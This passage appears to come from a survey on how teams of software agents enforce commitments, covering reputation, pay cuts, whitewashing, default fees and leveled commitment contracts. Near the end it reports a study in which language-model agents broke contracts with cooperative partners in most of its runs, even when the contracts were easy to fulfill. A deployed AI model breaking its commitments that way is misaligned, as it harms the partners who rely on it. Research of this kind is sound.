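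If everyone knew the full history of all gifts, money would be unnecessary. People could keep an imaginary balance for each person that rises when they give something and falls when they receive something. For example, George would give John bananas if John's balance were high enough. Kocherlakota's *Money is Memory* (1996) proves that any distribution of goods a society can achieve with money is also achievable if people know the full histories of everyone they have had direct or indirect contact with. Money can't always achieve every distribution that these histories can, so it is a more limited record.

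The argument assumes that, as in a team that relies on reputation, nobody can force others to keep their promises. But a balance that falls with every purchase is a poor record of reliability. After buying the bananas, John has no money, just like someone who has never given anyone anything. A peer would have to know what John had earned, not just what he had left. Unlike spending money, receiving a valuable task does not use up an agent's good reputation score in SPIRE.

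A record of conduct may also be out of date. In *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment*, Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996) study an economy with money and a public record of all past actions that is updated only after a delay. They treat both as imperfect ways to track what people have done, and examine how the length of the delay affects the best outcome the economy can reach.

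*Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with 456 people that compared money with a record of conduct. Participants played in groups of eight and met a random, anonymous partner each period. One person in each pair could give up 6 points to raise the other's payoff from 4 to 20. The roles alternated, so everyone would gain over time if they all helped, but each person could save points by refusing.

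Some groups had no further tools. Others had a record that rose by one when a person gave help and fell by one when they received it, and participants could see whether a partner's balance was above zero. Groups in a third treatment each had four worthless tokens that people could exchange for help. By the last of five games, people without previous experience helped 47 percent of the time with neither tool, 60 percent with the record and 72 percent with tokens. Among people who had taken part before, the rates were 29, 55 and 95 percent.

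In the experiment, earnings were a sign of cooperation only in the groups with tokens, where people who helped more often earned more on average. In groups with the record or with neither tool, those who rarely helped earned the most. Someone who judged others by their earnings would therefore have identified the uncooperative people in the token groups but preferred them in the other groups.

Bigoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of tokens. A person who refused to help usually ran out of tokens and could not buy help, and anyone who helped such a person earned no token. Under the record, people gained a point for helping anyone, so those who never helped could still find partners while their balance fell below zero. When participants could create tokens freely, the pattern of exchange broke down and people helped even less than with the record.

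In another treatment, participants had both tokens and the record. They traded with tokens and ignored the record, and in the last game they helped 62 percent of the time, less than with tokens alone. So people may look at what others can pay even when they have direct information about conduct. But the tokens were not wages, and participants could not see one another's earnings.

### When others can see who is rich

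Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, argues that a good reputation works like money, because a person known for helping can get help when they need it. People with money may also be given a good reputation, but it does not follow from Milinski's argument that they have earned it.

In *Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation*, Hackel and Zaki ran two economic games in which they controlled how much money each participant started with and could share. People gave more back to richer givers than to poorer givers who had shared the same proportion of their money (for example, 20 out of 100 and 2 out of 10). Richer givers also gained better reputations and attracted more investment.

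Participants who paid more attention to how much they received than to how generous the giver was favored rich givers most strongly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality*, Hackel calls this seeing kindness through "wealth-tinted glasses". The researchers had decided who was rich, so wealth was not a sign of a person's character. The study therefore shows how people misread wealth, and is not evidence that rich people are more reliable.

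A peer that judges agents by the value of what they deliver could make the same error. An agent with the most valuable tasks delivers more value than one with low-value tasks, even if both keep every commitment. Under the ranking policy, the error would add to the advantage of agents already at the top. The peer could avoid it by comparing the share of commitments each agent keeps, which requires a record of conduct.

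People may also favor the rich because they expect to gain more from them, even if they don't consider them more trustworthy. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* reports an online experiment with 1,080 participants in which people made costlier efforts to cooperate with wealthier partners to keep those connections. They also tended to seek out wealthier partners, and inequality grew as a result.

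Making wealth visible can harm the whole group. In *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks*, Nishi and colleagues found that people cooperated less, formed fewer connections and ended up with less wealth when they could see how much others had. Richer and poorer participants reacted differently. High initial inequality did relatively little harm by itself. A team that publishes its members' pay to expose unreliable agents could therefore lose some cooperation among the reliable ones. Software agents would react this way only if their designers or their training had given them similar habits.

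## When the threat of lower pay works and how agents escape it

Lower pay deters an agent from breaking a commitment only if it expects to lose more later than it gains now. An agent has less to lose if it can leave the team, change its name or stop working soon. SPIRE's agents could not leave or change their names, so most of what researchers know about these escapes comes from economics, where the party that breaks its promise is usually a seller or an employee.

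### The deterrence condition

Suppose a default brings an agent a one-time gain of G, after its share of the group cost. Let L₁ be the pay it loses in the first week afterwards, L₂ the pay it loses in the second, and so on. With a time discount factor of δ, the agent keeps its commitment if

G < δL₁ + δ²L₂ + δ³L₃ + …

SPIRE's agents made this comparison with a loss that stayed the same every week. The general form also covers losses that shrink over time or end when the agent leaves.

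For example, a reliable agent might earn 100 a week. If it defaults, the team cuts its pay to 60 for ten weeks and then restores it. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, losing 40 a week for ten weeks counts as a loss of 234 today. The agent will turn down an offer that brings in 200 more than its task and accept one that brings in 250 more. If the team notices only half of all defaults, the expected loss is 117, and the agent will accept both offers.

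### When the agent can leave

Now suppose that another team would hire the agent at once without checking its record. After a default, the agent can either accept the lower pay or leave. If it leaves, it loses only the difference between the 100 it used to earn and its pay on the new team. The table shows the largest gain from defaulting that the threat of lower pay can outweigh.

| Weekly pay elsewhere | Largest gain deterred if the agent leaves for good | Largest gain deterred if it can return after ten weeks with a clean record |
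|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | 234 | 234 |
| 75 | 225 | 147 |
| 90 | 90 | 59 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A harsher pay cut would not help in the lower rows, because the agent would leave before losing the money. To deter default there, the team has to pay reliable agents more than they could earn elsewhere. If leaving is permanent, deterring a default that gains the agent G requires a weekly premium of at least G(1 − δ)/δ, which is 20 a week for a gain of 180. The team pays this premium to all its reliable agents, including those that would never have defaulted.

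The last column applies if a record improves with time alone. In SPIRE, each old score halves every week whether or not the agent works, so an agent free to leave could work in another team until its penalty fades. A designer can prevent this by letting scores recover only as agents complete tasks, but an old default would then count for longer against an honest agent that was away for repairs.

An agent could escape most of the penalty in SPIRE's discount policy by moving to another team. An agent that defaults five times a week loses about 506 of the 1,750 it could earn from team tasks. If another team would pay it 1,700, moving limits its loss to 50 a week. Moving is less attractive if other teams learn of its defaults or treat its low past pay as a bad sign.

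### Why reliable agents need a premium

Economists arrived at the same condition by asking why sellers keep promises that no court enforces. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) considers a firm whose customers cannot judge a product's quality until they have bought it. Under ordinary competition, the price falls to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then earns nothing above its costs on future sales, so it does better to sell shoddy goods once at the price of good ones. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality.

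Firms stay honest only if the price remains far enough above cost. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a firm that could gain 100 by cheating once must expect to earn at least 5 above cost in every later period. A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because a cheat can sell more goods at that price. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still works at this interest rate if the cheat's extra output is less than 20 times what it would sell honestly. An agent that can break many commitments in the same week has a similar advantage to a cheat that can expand its sales.

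The premium should attract new firms until the extra profit disappears. Firms can't compete by cutting the price, because buyers know that a lower price would remove the firm's reason to be honest. They compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo or an expensive sign. This spending serves as collateral, and the premium becomes an ordinary return on it. In a team of agents, the effort an agent puts into learning the team's own systems could play the same role, since that knowledge is worth less elsewhere.

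The premium also repays a seller for building up its reputation, as Shapiro showed in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). In a 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, he derived the price that makes honesty just worthwhile at an interest rate of r:

price = cost of good quality + r × (cost of good quality − cost of minimum quality)

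If a good product costs 50 to make, a minimum-quality product costs 30 and the interest rate is 10 percent, the good product sells for 52. A seller with a good reputation could save 20 by cheating once, but it would lose 2 in every later period, a loss with a present value of 20. A new seller without a reputation must sell its first good product for 30. It loses 20 on that sale and earns the money back at 2 a period. If new sellers could charge more than 30, some would enter, sell one minimum-quality product at a profit and disappear.

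The premium must be larger when buyers react slowly. If they take four periods to notice a change in quality, the price in this example rises from 52 to about 59. Shapiro also considers a reputation that combines old and new behavior, as in the linear model of Das and colleagues. With a forgetting factor of γ, the premium is r/(1 − γ) times the difference in cost. It is 4 if γ is 0.5 and 20 if γ is 0.9, because a loss is a weaker deterrent when it happens more slowly.

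*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) applies similar reasoning to wages. Employers cannot watch every worker all the time, and workers would shirk if they could immediately find another job at the same wage after being dismissed. One firm can solve this by paying more than the others, but the difference disappears when every firm raises its wages. The higher wages also reduce hiring, however, and the resulting unemployment means that dismissed workers lose income while they look for another job.

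In this model, the wage must exceed the value of being out of work, plus the cost of effort, by at least

cost of effort × (r + b) / q

Here b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, and q is the rate at which employers catch shirkers. If effort costs a worker 100 a month and the monthly rates are 1 percent for r, 2 percent for b and 10 percent for q, the premium is 30. It doubles if employers catch shirkers half as often. The threat of having to take a worse-paid job has the same effect as the threat of unemployment.

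These models differ in who learns about the broken promise. Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer knows by the next period and never forgets, and in Shapiro's basic model every buyer knows the quality of a seller's last product. In the wage model, only the worker's own employer has to find out.

The economic historian Avner Greif studied a case between these extremes, the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. These merchants relied on agents abroad, shared news by letter and refused to hire an agent who had cheated any member of their group. Because an agent who cheated one merchant lost work with all of them, each merchant could keep agents honest with a smaller premium. Merchants also had a selfish reason to avoid known cheats, because a cheat had little other work to lose and would have needed higher pay to stay honest.

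### Coming back under a new name

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm that cheats cannot return to the same industry under another name. Online, a new name may be easy to get. Shedding a bad record this way is called whitewashing, and SPIRE's rules would reward it because every agent starts with the best possible score. An agent with a poor record could return as a newcomer and share first place under the ranking policy.

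A team can prevent this by starting newcomers with a poor record. If each new agent began with a score of 5 under the discount policy, then by the published formula, a newcomer that never defaulted would lose a total of about 360, or a fifth of a week's task pay, before its score faded. With a starting score of 10, it would lose about 870.

These figures also limit what other agents can lose. When new agents start with a score of 5, an agent with a lower score can always start again and lose only 360, so the team cannot treat its unreliable members more harshly than it treats strangers.

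In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in a game where players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Some players leave each period and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name but not who is using it. If names were permanent, players could keep almost everyone cooperating by defecting only against those who had misbehaved in the previous period.

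When players can change names freely, newcomers have to cooperate with established players even though those players defect against them part of the time. If a tenth of a large population leaves each period, established players must defect in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers, and average income is about 5 percent lower than under full cooperation. If only 2 percent leave, the loss is about 1 percent.

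Punishing newcomers only after a period in which someone defected would spare few of them, because in a large population someone defects by mistake in almost every period. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium of their game does significantly better than dues.

They also find that dues paid to established members waste less than a slow start that limits newcomers to small stakes. As far as deterrence goes, a team may do better to give newcomers ordinary tasks at reduced pay and share the difference among established members than to give newcomers only trivial tasks.

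An entry fee for each name makes the dues explicit. If the money goes back to the members, the group as a whole loses nothing. But a fee high enough to deter rich members may keep poor ones out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players expect to stay for ten periods, and rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. Given the game's payoffs, the fee must exceed 100 to deter a rich player, but the whole stay is worth only 10 to a poor one. A fee also discourages honest newcomers who plan a short stay.

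Friedman and Resnick propose a way to spare honest newcomers these costs. A trusted intermediary gives each person one identifier for a particular community and never issues a second. The intermediary uses a blind signature to certify the identifier without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other members can then trust a newcomer without knowing who it is.

The intermediary must still be able to tell when two requests come from the same person. If one owner can create any number of software agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner.

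### What an established name was worth on eBay

On the auction site eBay, sellers can abandon a bad record by registering again, but they lose their good ratings too. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, tested how much those ratings were worth. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 (buyers who had rated him positively minus those who had rated him negatively). He created seven new seller identities and prepared pairs of similar lots. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under a new one. Buyers received the same service either way.

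The established name sold 63 percent of its lots, compared with 56 percent for the new names. Across 198 pairs, the researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the established name. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from about 1 percent less to 19 percent more. Part of the difference may have come from returning customers. People who had left Swanson feedback before accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on the established name's lots and 11 percent on the new names' lots.

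At the median price of $14.99, the premium was worth $1.23 per sale. A seller who kept a buyer's $15 without sending the cards, and lost the whole premium as a result, would be worse off after about 13 more sales. Swanson typically listed dozens of items a week, so this threat would be serious for a dealer like him but weak for someone with only a few items to sell.

However, a single complaint would not cost an established seller its whole premium. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new identities one or two negative ratings and compared them with new identities that had none. Those with negative ratings sold 14 of 35 lots and the others sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay.

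The sample was small, and the complaints came from accounts with no history. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers looked only at the net score on the auction page, which hardly differed between the sellers. Buyers paid extra for a long record but did not clearly punish bad conduct. Such a premium costs an honest newcomer money without giving it much reason to stay honest.

### A known end date

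An agent that breaks its last commitment has no later pay to lose. Klein and Leffler point out that this can make the threat of lower pay fail for every earlier commitment too. If everyone knows that a firm will close after its tenth period, it will cheat in that period however large the premium. Buyers expect this and will not pay for quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

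SPIRE's agents did not reason backwards like this, so in Glass and Grosz's simulations, teams that knew their end date defaulted more often only in the final weeks.

The threat of lower pay still works if agents do not know when the work will end. If the team has a 5 percent chance of breaking up each week, the ten-week pay cut costs the agent that earns 100 a week an expected 187 instead of 234. If the agent knew the end date, a cut starting one week before it would cost only 36. However, keeping the date uncertain makes it harder for honest agents, including newcomers, to plan their next job.

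Another defence is to let agents sell their names when they leave. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which the prospect of a sale gives an agent reason to protect its name until it leaves. But honest newcomers must then buy a name or start without one, and a less able agent may end up with a good name. A team could also hold back some pay until an agent leaves, which would be hardest on newcomers with no savings.

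### One large default after a long good record

Even a well-designed threat fails if an offer is large enough. The agent that stands to lose 234 will still default for an extra 300. An agent's good record can make its default more damaging if the team gives its most valuable tasks to reliable agents, as the ranking policy does.

An agent can also build a good record to exploit it later. Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, note that eBay's summary score left out the prices of the items that buyers had complained about, so a seller could be honest about cheap items and cheat on an occasional expensive one.

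A team can make defaults on valuable tasks less profitable by counting them more heavily and by paying a larger premium for such tasks, as Shapiro's formula requires for higher quality. It can also limit the total value of the tasks one agent holds. If the limit rises with experience, honest newcomers have to wait for the best-paid work.

In *Macau* (IJCAI 2013), Hazard and Singh developed a general test of how reputation systems fare against a strategic agent. In their simulations, the agent repeatedly decides whether to do a costly favor for a perfectly patient partner. For each starting reputation, a program tries every sequence of favors and refusals up to a time limit and finds the most profitable one. It then compares the agent's current reputation with its next one. If the two are equal, the reputation has settled.

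A good reputation system should settle on one reputation for each kind of agent, whatever others believed about it at first. It should do so quickly, with small errors along the way, and more desirable partners should end up with higher reputations.

A common method that bases reputation on the share of past dealings that went well did poorly. When payment was proportional to reputation, agents did no favors and used up their reputations, however patient they were. When payment rose more steeply at high reputations, patient agents could be distinguished from impatient ones, but the best strategy was still to build up a reputation and then exploit it.

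A method that estimated each agent's patience had an average error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.4 or more for the common method. Hazard and Singh had earlier helped develop the patience-based method. Most of their tests used agents with a δ of 0.8 or less, so the tests provide little evidence about very patient agents, which have the most reason to protect a reputation.

### Nothing left to lose

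A bad record can make an agent more careful. Aperjis and her coauthors model a reputation that counts only an agent's recorded betrayals, or "black marks". All agents have the same character, but the temptation to betray varies from one meeting to the next. Partners stop trusting an agent once it reaches a certain number of marks. Aperjis and her coauthors prove that, until then, agents with more marks are less likely to betray.

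For example, suppose partners stop trusting an agent after two marks. An honest meeting is worth 1 to the agent, the extra gain from betrayal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving to the next period. By the model's equations, an agent with no marks betrays in 38 percent of meetings and an agent with one mark in about 7 percent. The agent with one mark betrays less often because a second mark would eliminate all its future income, whereas a first mark only reduces it.

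After the second mark, the agent has no future income to protect. In the model, it leaves and a new agent replaces it. If a team kept such agents, further pay cuts would have no effect, as happens on the flat stretch at the bottom of SPIRE's S-shaped pay factor.

Hazard and Singh found a similar trap in a system that gave less weight to uncertain records. Agents whose reputation was below a certain threshold had no incentive to improve it, while agents above the threshold always behaved well.

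A team can exclude an agent in this position or give it a realistic way to recover. Recovery works only if the first few kept commitments raise the agent's pay by more than the offers it has to refuse are worth. The team could stop counting defaults once a score reaches 5, so that no agent falls onto the flat part of the curve. A starting score of 5 would then be enough to make whitewashing pointless, and it would cost newcomers about 360 instead of 870. But once an agent reached the limit, further defaults that week would not reduce its later pay.

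## Fees, deposits and contracts

A pay cut spreads the cost of breaking a commitment over the following weeks. A team can instead charge a default fee, a fixed sum that the agent pays at once. The agent then only has to compare the fee with what it gains by leaving.

Charging a fee for each default removes much of the guesswork about how strongly a penalty will deter an agent. An agent with a discount factor δ of 0.9 counts a ten-week cut in weekly pay from 100 to 60 as a loss of 234. With a δ of 0.5, it counts the same cut as a loss of only 40, and in its last week on the team the cut costs it nothing. A fee of 234 deters the same defaults in all three cases, provided the team can collect it.

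Once an agent has paid a fee, however, the matter is closed, and the team has no score it can use to decide to give the agent less important work. An agent could pay ten fees in a row and still be in charge of next week's most valuable backup.

### Paying to leave a contract

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies fees in contracts between two self-interested agents. The contract specifies what each side will do, the price, and a default fee for each side. Either side can leave by paying its fee to the other, which frees both from their obligations, including payment of the price. The fees set the level of commitment, which ranges from none when they are zero to effectively binding when they are high enough.

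Ordinary contracts also contain penalties, but these usually serve to keep the parties to their agreement. In a leveled commitment contract, both sides expect that one of them will sometimes pay and leave, because better opportunities may appear after they sign. A binding contract cannot make use of such opportunities. A contingency contract, which lists in advance the outcome for each possible event, can in principle. Sandholm and Lesser argue that it is often impractical for software agents because their owners may not foresee every event, the list grows very quickly when combinations of events matter, and an agent may lie about an event that only it can observe. With a fee, each agent decides for itself whether to leave, and nobody has to check its reasons.

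The right to leave a contract can also save time. An agent can bid for a job on a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins. It can also offer the same job to several other agents at once and, if more than one accepts, pay to leave the extra contracts.

Sandholm and Lesser had published a short version of the idea in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996). By 2001, they could cite several implementations. Mitsubishi had used leveled commitment contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan, and other groups had used them in automated negotiation for manufacturing and in a digital library.

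### A deal that only works with an exit

One of their examples, adapted here to a backup, shows how fees can make a deal possible. A client needs a backup next week, and a worker could run it. If they sign nothing, the client will later hire another supplier, at a price equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The worker will take another job, equally likely to pay anything between 0 and 110. The client therefore expects to pay 50 and the worker expects to earn 55. No binding contract suits both, because the client would refuse any price above 50 and the worker any price below 55.

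Suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a fee of 30 for the client and 20 for the worker. Before the backup is due, each learns its own alternative but not the other's. The worker is the first to announce whether it is leaving.

If the worker stays, the client leaves when another supplier's price plus the fee of 30 comes to less than 52.5. This happens when the other price is below 22.5, so the probability is 22.5 percent. The worker has to allow for it. If its other job pays y, it expects to earn:

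- y − 20 if it leaves
- 0.225 × (y + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5 if it stays

Leaving is better when y is above about 87. The table gives the average results, including fees.

| | Client pays | Worker earns |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Contract at 52.5 with fees of 30 and 20 | 45.8 | 61.7 |

Both sides gain because the contract keeps them together when their alternatives are poor and lets them part when they have good ones. Without a contract, they part even if the worker's other job pays 10 and the client's other supplier charges 90. A binding contract keeps them together even if the other job pays 100 and the other supplier charges 10.

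The fees have to be in a range where both sides gain from the contract. For example, if the price is 52.5 and only the worker may leave, its fee for leaving must be between 2.5 and about 34. With a lower fee, the worker would leave so often that the client would do better without a contract. With a higher fee, the worker could leave so rarely that it would do better to wait for other work.

### Waiting for the other side to pay

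In this example, the worker sometimes stays when it should leave. Suppose its other job pays 80. If it leaves, it keeps 60 after the fee, which is more than the contract price of 52.5. But if it stays, there is a 22.5 percent chance that the client will leave and pay it 30, and the worker can then take the other job as well. Staying is therefore worth about 65 on average. If the client's other supplier charges 40, the client stays too, because leaving would cost it 70. The backup goes ahead, although the two would have been 40 better off in total if they had ended the contract.

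If the worker left for every job that paid more than 72.5, the worker and the client together would earn about 1.9 more on average. The hesitation therefore wastes a small part of the contract's total gain of about 11. Sandholm and Lesser prove that a suitable leveled commitment contract can still give both sides a higher expected income than any given binding contract. Apart from a technical limit on the offers, this requires only some chance that the client will find a supplier for less than the worker expects to earn elsewhere, or that the worker will find a job for more than the client expects to pay elsewhere.

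Whether a side leaves the contract can depend on the order of the announcements. The side that announces last has no reason to wait, so it leaves if its alternative is still better after the fee, unless the other side has already left. If both sides have to decide without knowing the other's choice, both may stay in the contract.

Each agent would therefore like to announce its decision last. To prevent this when there is no trusted third party, Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the agents send each other their decisions in encrypted form. They exchange the keys only after both messages have arrived, so neither can change its decision in response to the other's.

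Agents may also leave a contract, sign a similar one and leave again in an endless cycle. Fees that start low and rise over time prevent this by making it expensive to leave late. Lesser and a co-author (2011) had agents negotiate the fee along with the price.

### When a fee discourages commitment

Committing to a task is more attractive with a default fee than under a binding contract, but less attractive than when defaulting is free. Teague and Sonenberg, in *Investigating Commitment Flexibility in Multi-Agent Contracts*, compared default fees with an internal reluctance to default, similar to SPIRE's brownie points. Agents decided whether to commit to a task in a first round of offers, and could default on it for a more valuable one in a second round. Some tasks required several agents to work together.

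Both methods deterred agents from defaulting. But the groups generally did worse with fees, because agents that expected better offers in the second round sometimes refused to commit to joint tasks in the first.

Suppose an agent can commit to a joint task worth 50, and there is an even chance that it will later be offered 120 for the same hour. If it waits for the offer without committing, its expected income is 60.

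| Terms of the commitment | Expected income if the agent commits |
|---|---|
| It can leave for nothing | 85 |
| It can leave for a fee of 30 | 70 |
| It can leave for a fee of 60 | 55 |
| It cannot leave | 50 |

The agent accepts the first two terms and refuses the others. With a fee of 60, the team loses a member who would have done the task half the time and paid 60 the other half. An internal reluctance to default takes no money from the agent, so it will not deter an agent that considers only income when accepting a task. The reluctance may still keep the agent from defaulting later.

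A pay cut can discourage commitment in the same way, because it also reduces what the agent can gain from a later offer. This could not happen in SPIRE, where the scheduler assigned the tasks and agents were not allowed to refuse them. In a team that relies on volunteers, an agent that expects many outside offers might avoid bad marks by promising very little.

### A fee in place of individual reputation

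Das and colleagues suggested using a fee in their linear model. They had estimated the group's loss from a default at about 2, so a designer could charge 2 for each default and stop keeping individual reputations. Agents should then behave roughly as if they all had a cutoff of 2.

Das and colleagues propose a fixed fee for defaulting. They expect it to bring in high revenue, keep behavior stable and avoid the free-rider problem, since the agent responsible for a default would bear its cost. But a fixed fee leaves agents less room to find better ways of behaving, particularly if conditions change. Das and colleagues inferred the proposal from their results with fixed cutoffs and did not simulate it.

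This estimate is probably a little too high. It comes from simulations in which a default also reduced the agent's pay through its individual reputation. Without individual reputation, that loss would disappear, and the best fee would be about 1.7 by the model's formulas. The difference would hardly affect incomes, because income changes little near the best cutoff.

A fee that varied with the damage could be more accurate than a fixed one. In the example of the backup worth 50 and the search worth 145, a covered default costs the other eleven members 100 in group costs, but one of them earns 50 as the replacement. Their net loss is 50. If nobody can step in, they lose 283. Suppose that the defaulting agent has to pay the others' net loss on top of its own share of the group cost:

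| | Agent keeps after the fee | Change for all twelve members together |
|---|---|---|
| It runs the backup | 50 | 50 |
| It takes the search and a replacement is free | 86 | 86 |
| It takes the search and nobody is free | −164 | −164 |

The agent's own income now equals the total for the team, so it takes the search only when that benefits everyone together.

Even this fee is incomplete, because an idle colleague who covers a default is unavailable to anyone else who may need them in the same hour. How much that matters depends on how many other offers arrive, which the designer may not know.

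### Where the money goes

In a leveled commitment contract, the side that breaks the deal pays the fee to the other side. This compensation is a large part of why the contract is worth signing. Suppose the client and the worker kept the same price and fees but had to pay the fees to an outsider. The worker would leave more readily, for any job that paid more than about 78, because it would no longer have a chance of collecting 30 from the client. But its average income would fall from 61.7 to 56.6, and the client's average cost would rise from 45.8 to almost exactly 50, leaving the client practically no reason to sign.

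A fee can also match the injured party's loss exactly. Sandholm and Lesser describe a rule from the US Federal Communications Commission's radio bandwidth auctions. Bidders could withdraw a winning bid, and the Commission then auctioned the item again. If the new price was lower, the bidder that had withdrawn paid the difference. The seller could not lose money from a withdrawal, but the bidder took a considerable risk because it did not know the fee until the second auction ended.

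SPIRE's discount policy compensates nobody, because the simulation discards the withheld pay. The amount withheld also has little to do with the damage. An agent that already defaults twice a week loses more than five times as much for a covered default as an agent with a clean record, although both defaults may harm the team equally.

A real team would have to decide what to do with the money it withholds. It could pay replacements a bonus, which would give agents more reason to stay available. If an agent makes one covered default a week, the 44 withheld from it each week would nearly double what its replacement earns from an average task. The part of the pay cut that comes from the group's reputation could not go toward the bonus, because outsiders never paid that money.

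Whoever receives the money may benefit from defaults. An agent that gets a large bonus for taking over a dropped task gains when its colleagues default, but a payment that only makes up for the loss avoids this problem. A team that keeps the fees gains by recording defaults that did not happen, so someone outside the team should decide whether a default took place.

### Contracts among learning agents

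*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied contracts to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximize their reward. A contract in this system is a rule that moves reward between agents, depending on what they do and on the state of their environment, without adding or removing any. One agent proposes the contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The contract doesn't forbid any action, so agents can't break it, but it reduces the reward they get for harmful actions.

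Their simplest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5, a player whose partner cooperates gets −1 for cooperating and −1.5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets −1.5 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Cooperation is now better in both cases, and both players want to sign because they expect −1 instead of −2.

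Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium in which the agents act rationally at each stage gives the highest possible total reward. But the agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain, because it offers the others just enough to make them accept. If several agents can make proposals, the total may fall short of the maximum, because an agent may act to improve its position before another agent proposes.

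The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five environments. Two were simple games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of investing in a common fund. The others required longer sequences of actions:

- In Harvest, agents eat apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An agent pays the others if it takes an apple from a sparse area.
- In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river. The others pay an agent for each piece it removes.
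- In Emergency Merge, cars delay an ambulance that loses 100 for every moment on the road, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance pays cars that let it pass.

The researchers designed the type of contract for each environment, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. With these contracts, groups of every size reached the highest possible total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that could give each other reward but couldn't commit to it did much worse.

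In Harvest and the larger Cleanup groups, ordinary training with contracts often failed because agents had to judge proposed contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two phases. For the first nine tenths of training, the program imposed random contracts so that the agents could learn what each was worth. After that, the agents learned which contracts to propose and accept.

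With the two-phase method, contracts did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents in almost every test of the three longer environments. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way and did best when they trained separately. In the investment game, the two-phase method did worse than the single program, particularly in larger groups, while ordinary training with contracts did well. Each result is an average of five runs.

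The simulation collects every payment automatically, so the results show what agents do when nobody can avoid paying. The results also depend on being able to identify the harmful action covered by the contract. Paying for each piece of waste removed is easy if the program counts the pieces. In a team that handles support requests, a similar contract would require a way to distinguish useful answers from those that are only quick.

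### Contracts in ordinary language

Later work has given agents more freedom to write their own terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on language models in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the matching color to enter each square. Apart from a few green chips, one player starts with only red and the other with only blue, so they often need each other's help. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

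Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves and then not pay. Wyse and colleagues added contracts that the program enforced. In one type, the players agreed on the squares they would pay for, and the program transferred the chips when they were due. A player that no longer had the promised chip immediately received a score of zero. In another type, the agreement was in ordinary language, and a separate language model read the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

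In some cases, agents cooperated more with the contracts than they had with ordinary trading. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each played only against a copy of itself. The results may therefore not carry over to stronger models or to agents with different owners.

The score of zero is a much harsher penalty than a default fee that matches the loss. The best total on these boards is 70 points per player, so a player could lose 70 points for failing to provide one chip worth 5. It would lose the same amount whether it had spent the chip on something better or merely miscounted. This rule leaves little reason to default, but Teague and Sonenberg's results suggest that a cautious agent might promise less.

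*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that were not self-enforcing. Language-model agents negotiated a catering supply contract and then carried it out over several weeks, while prices changed and some goods spoiled or went missing. The agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in between 16 and 90 percent of runs, and still broke them when they were easy to fulfill. When the researchers told the agents not to break contracts, or gave them institutional incentives to comply, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents also earned considerably less.

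The agents also had trouble negotiating. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The agents did not add clauses for unexpected events unless the researchers prompted them to. A right to leave for a fee might help, since the contract would not have to list those events, but the agents would still have to choose sensible fees.

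Contracts that move reward between agents also depend on the recipient valuing what the other agent gives up. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests contracts as one of four ways to sustain cooperation between language-model agents, notes that this condition often fails. For example, an owner may be attached to an object that would mean little to anyone else. This is less of a problem for agents that work for money, though they must still have the money to transfer.

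### Deposits, escrow and payment by result

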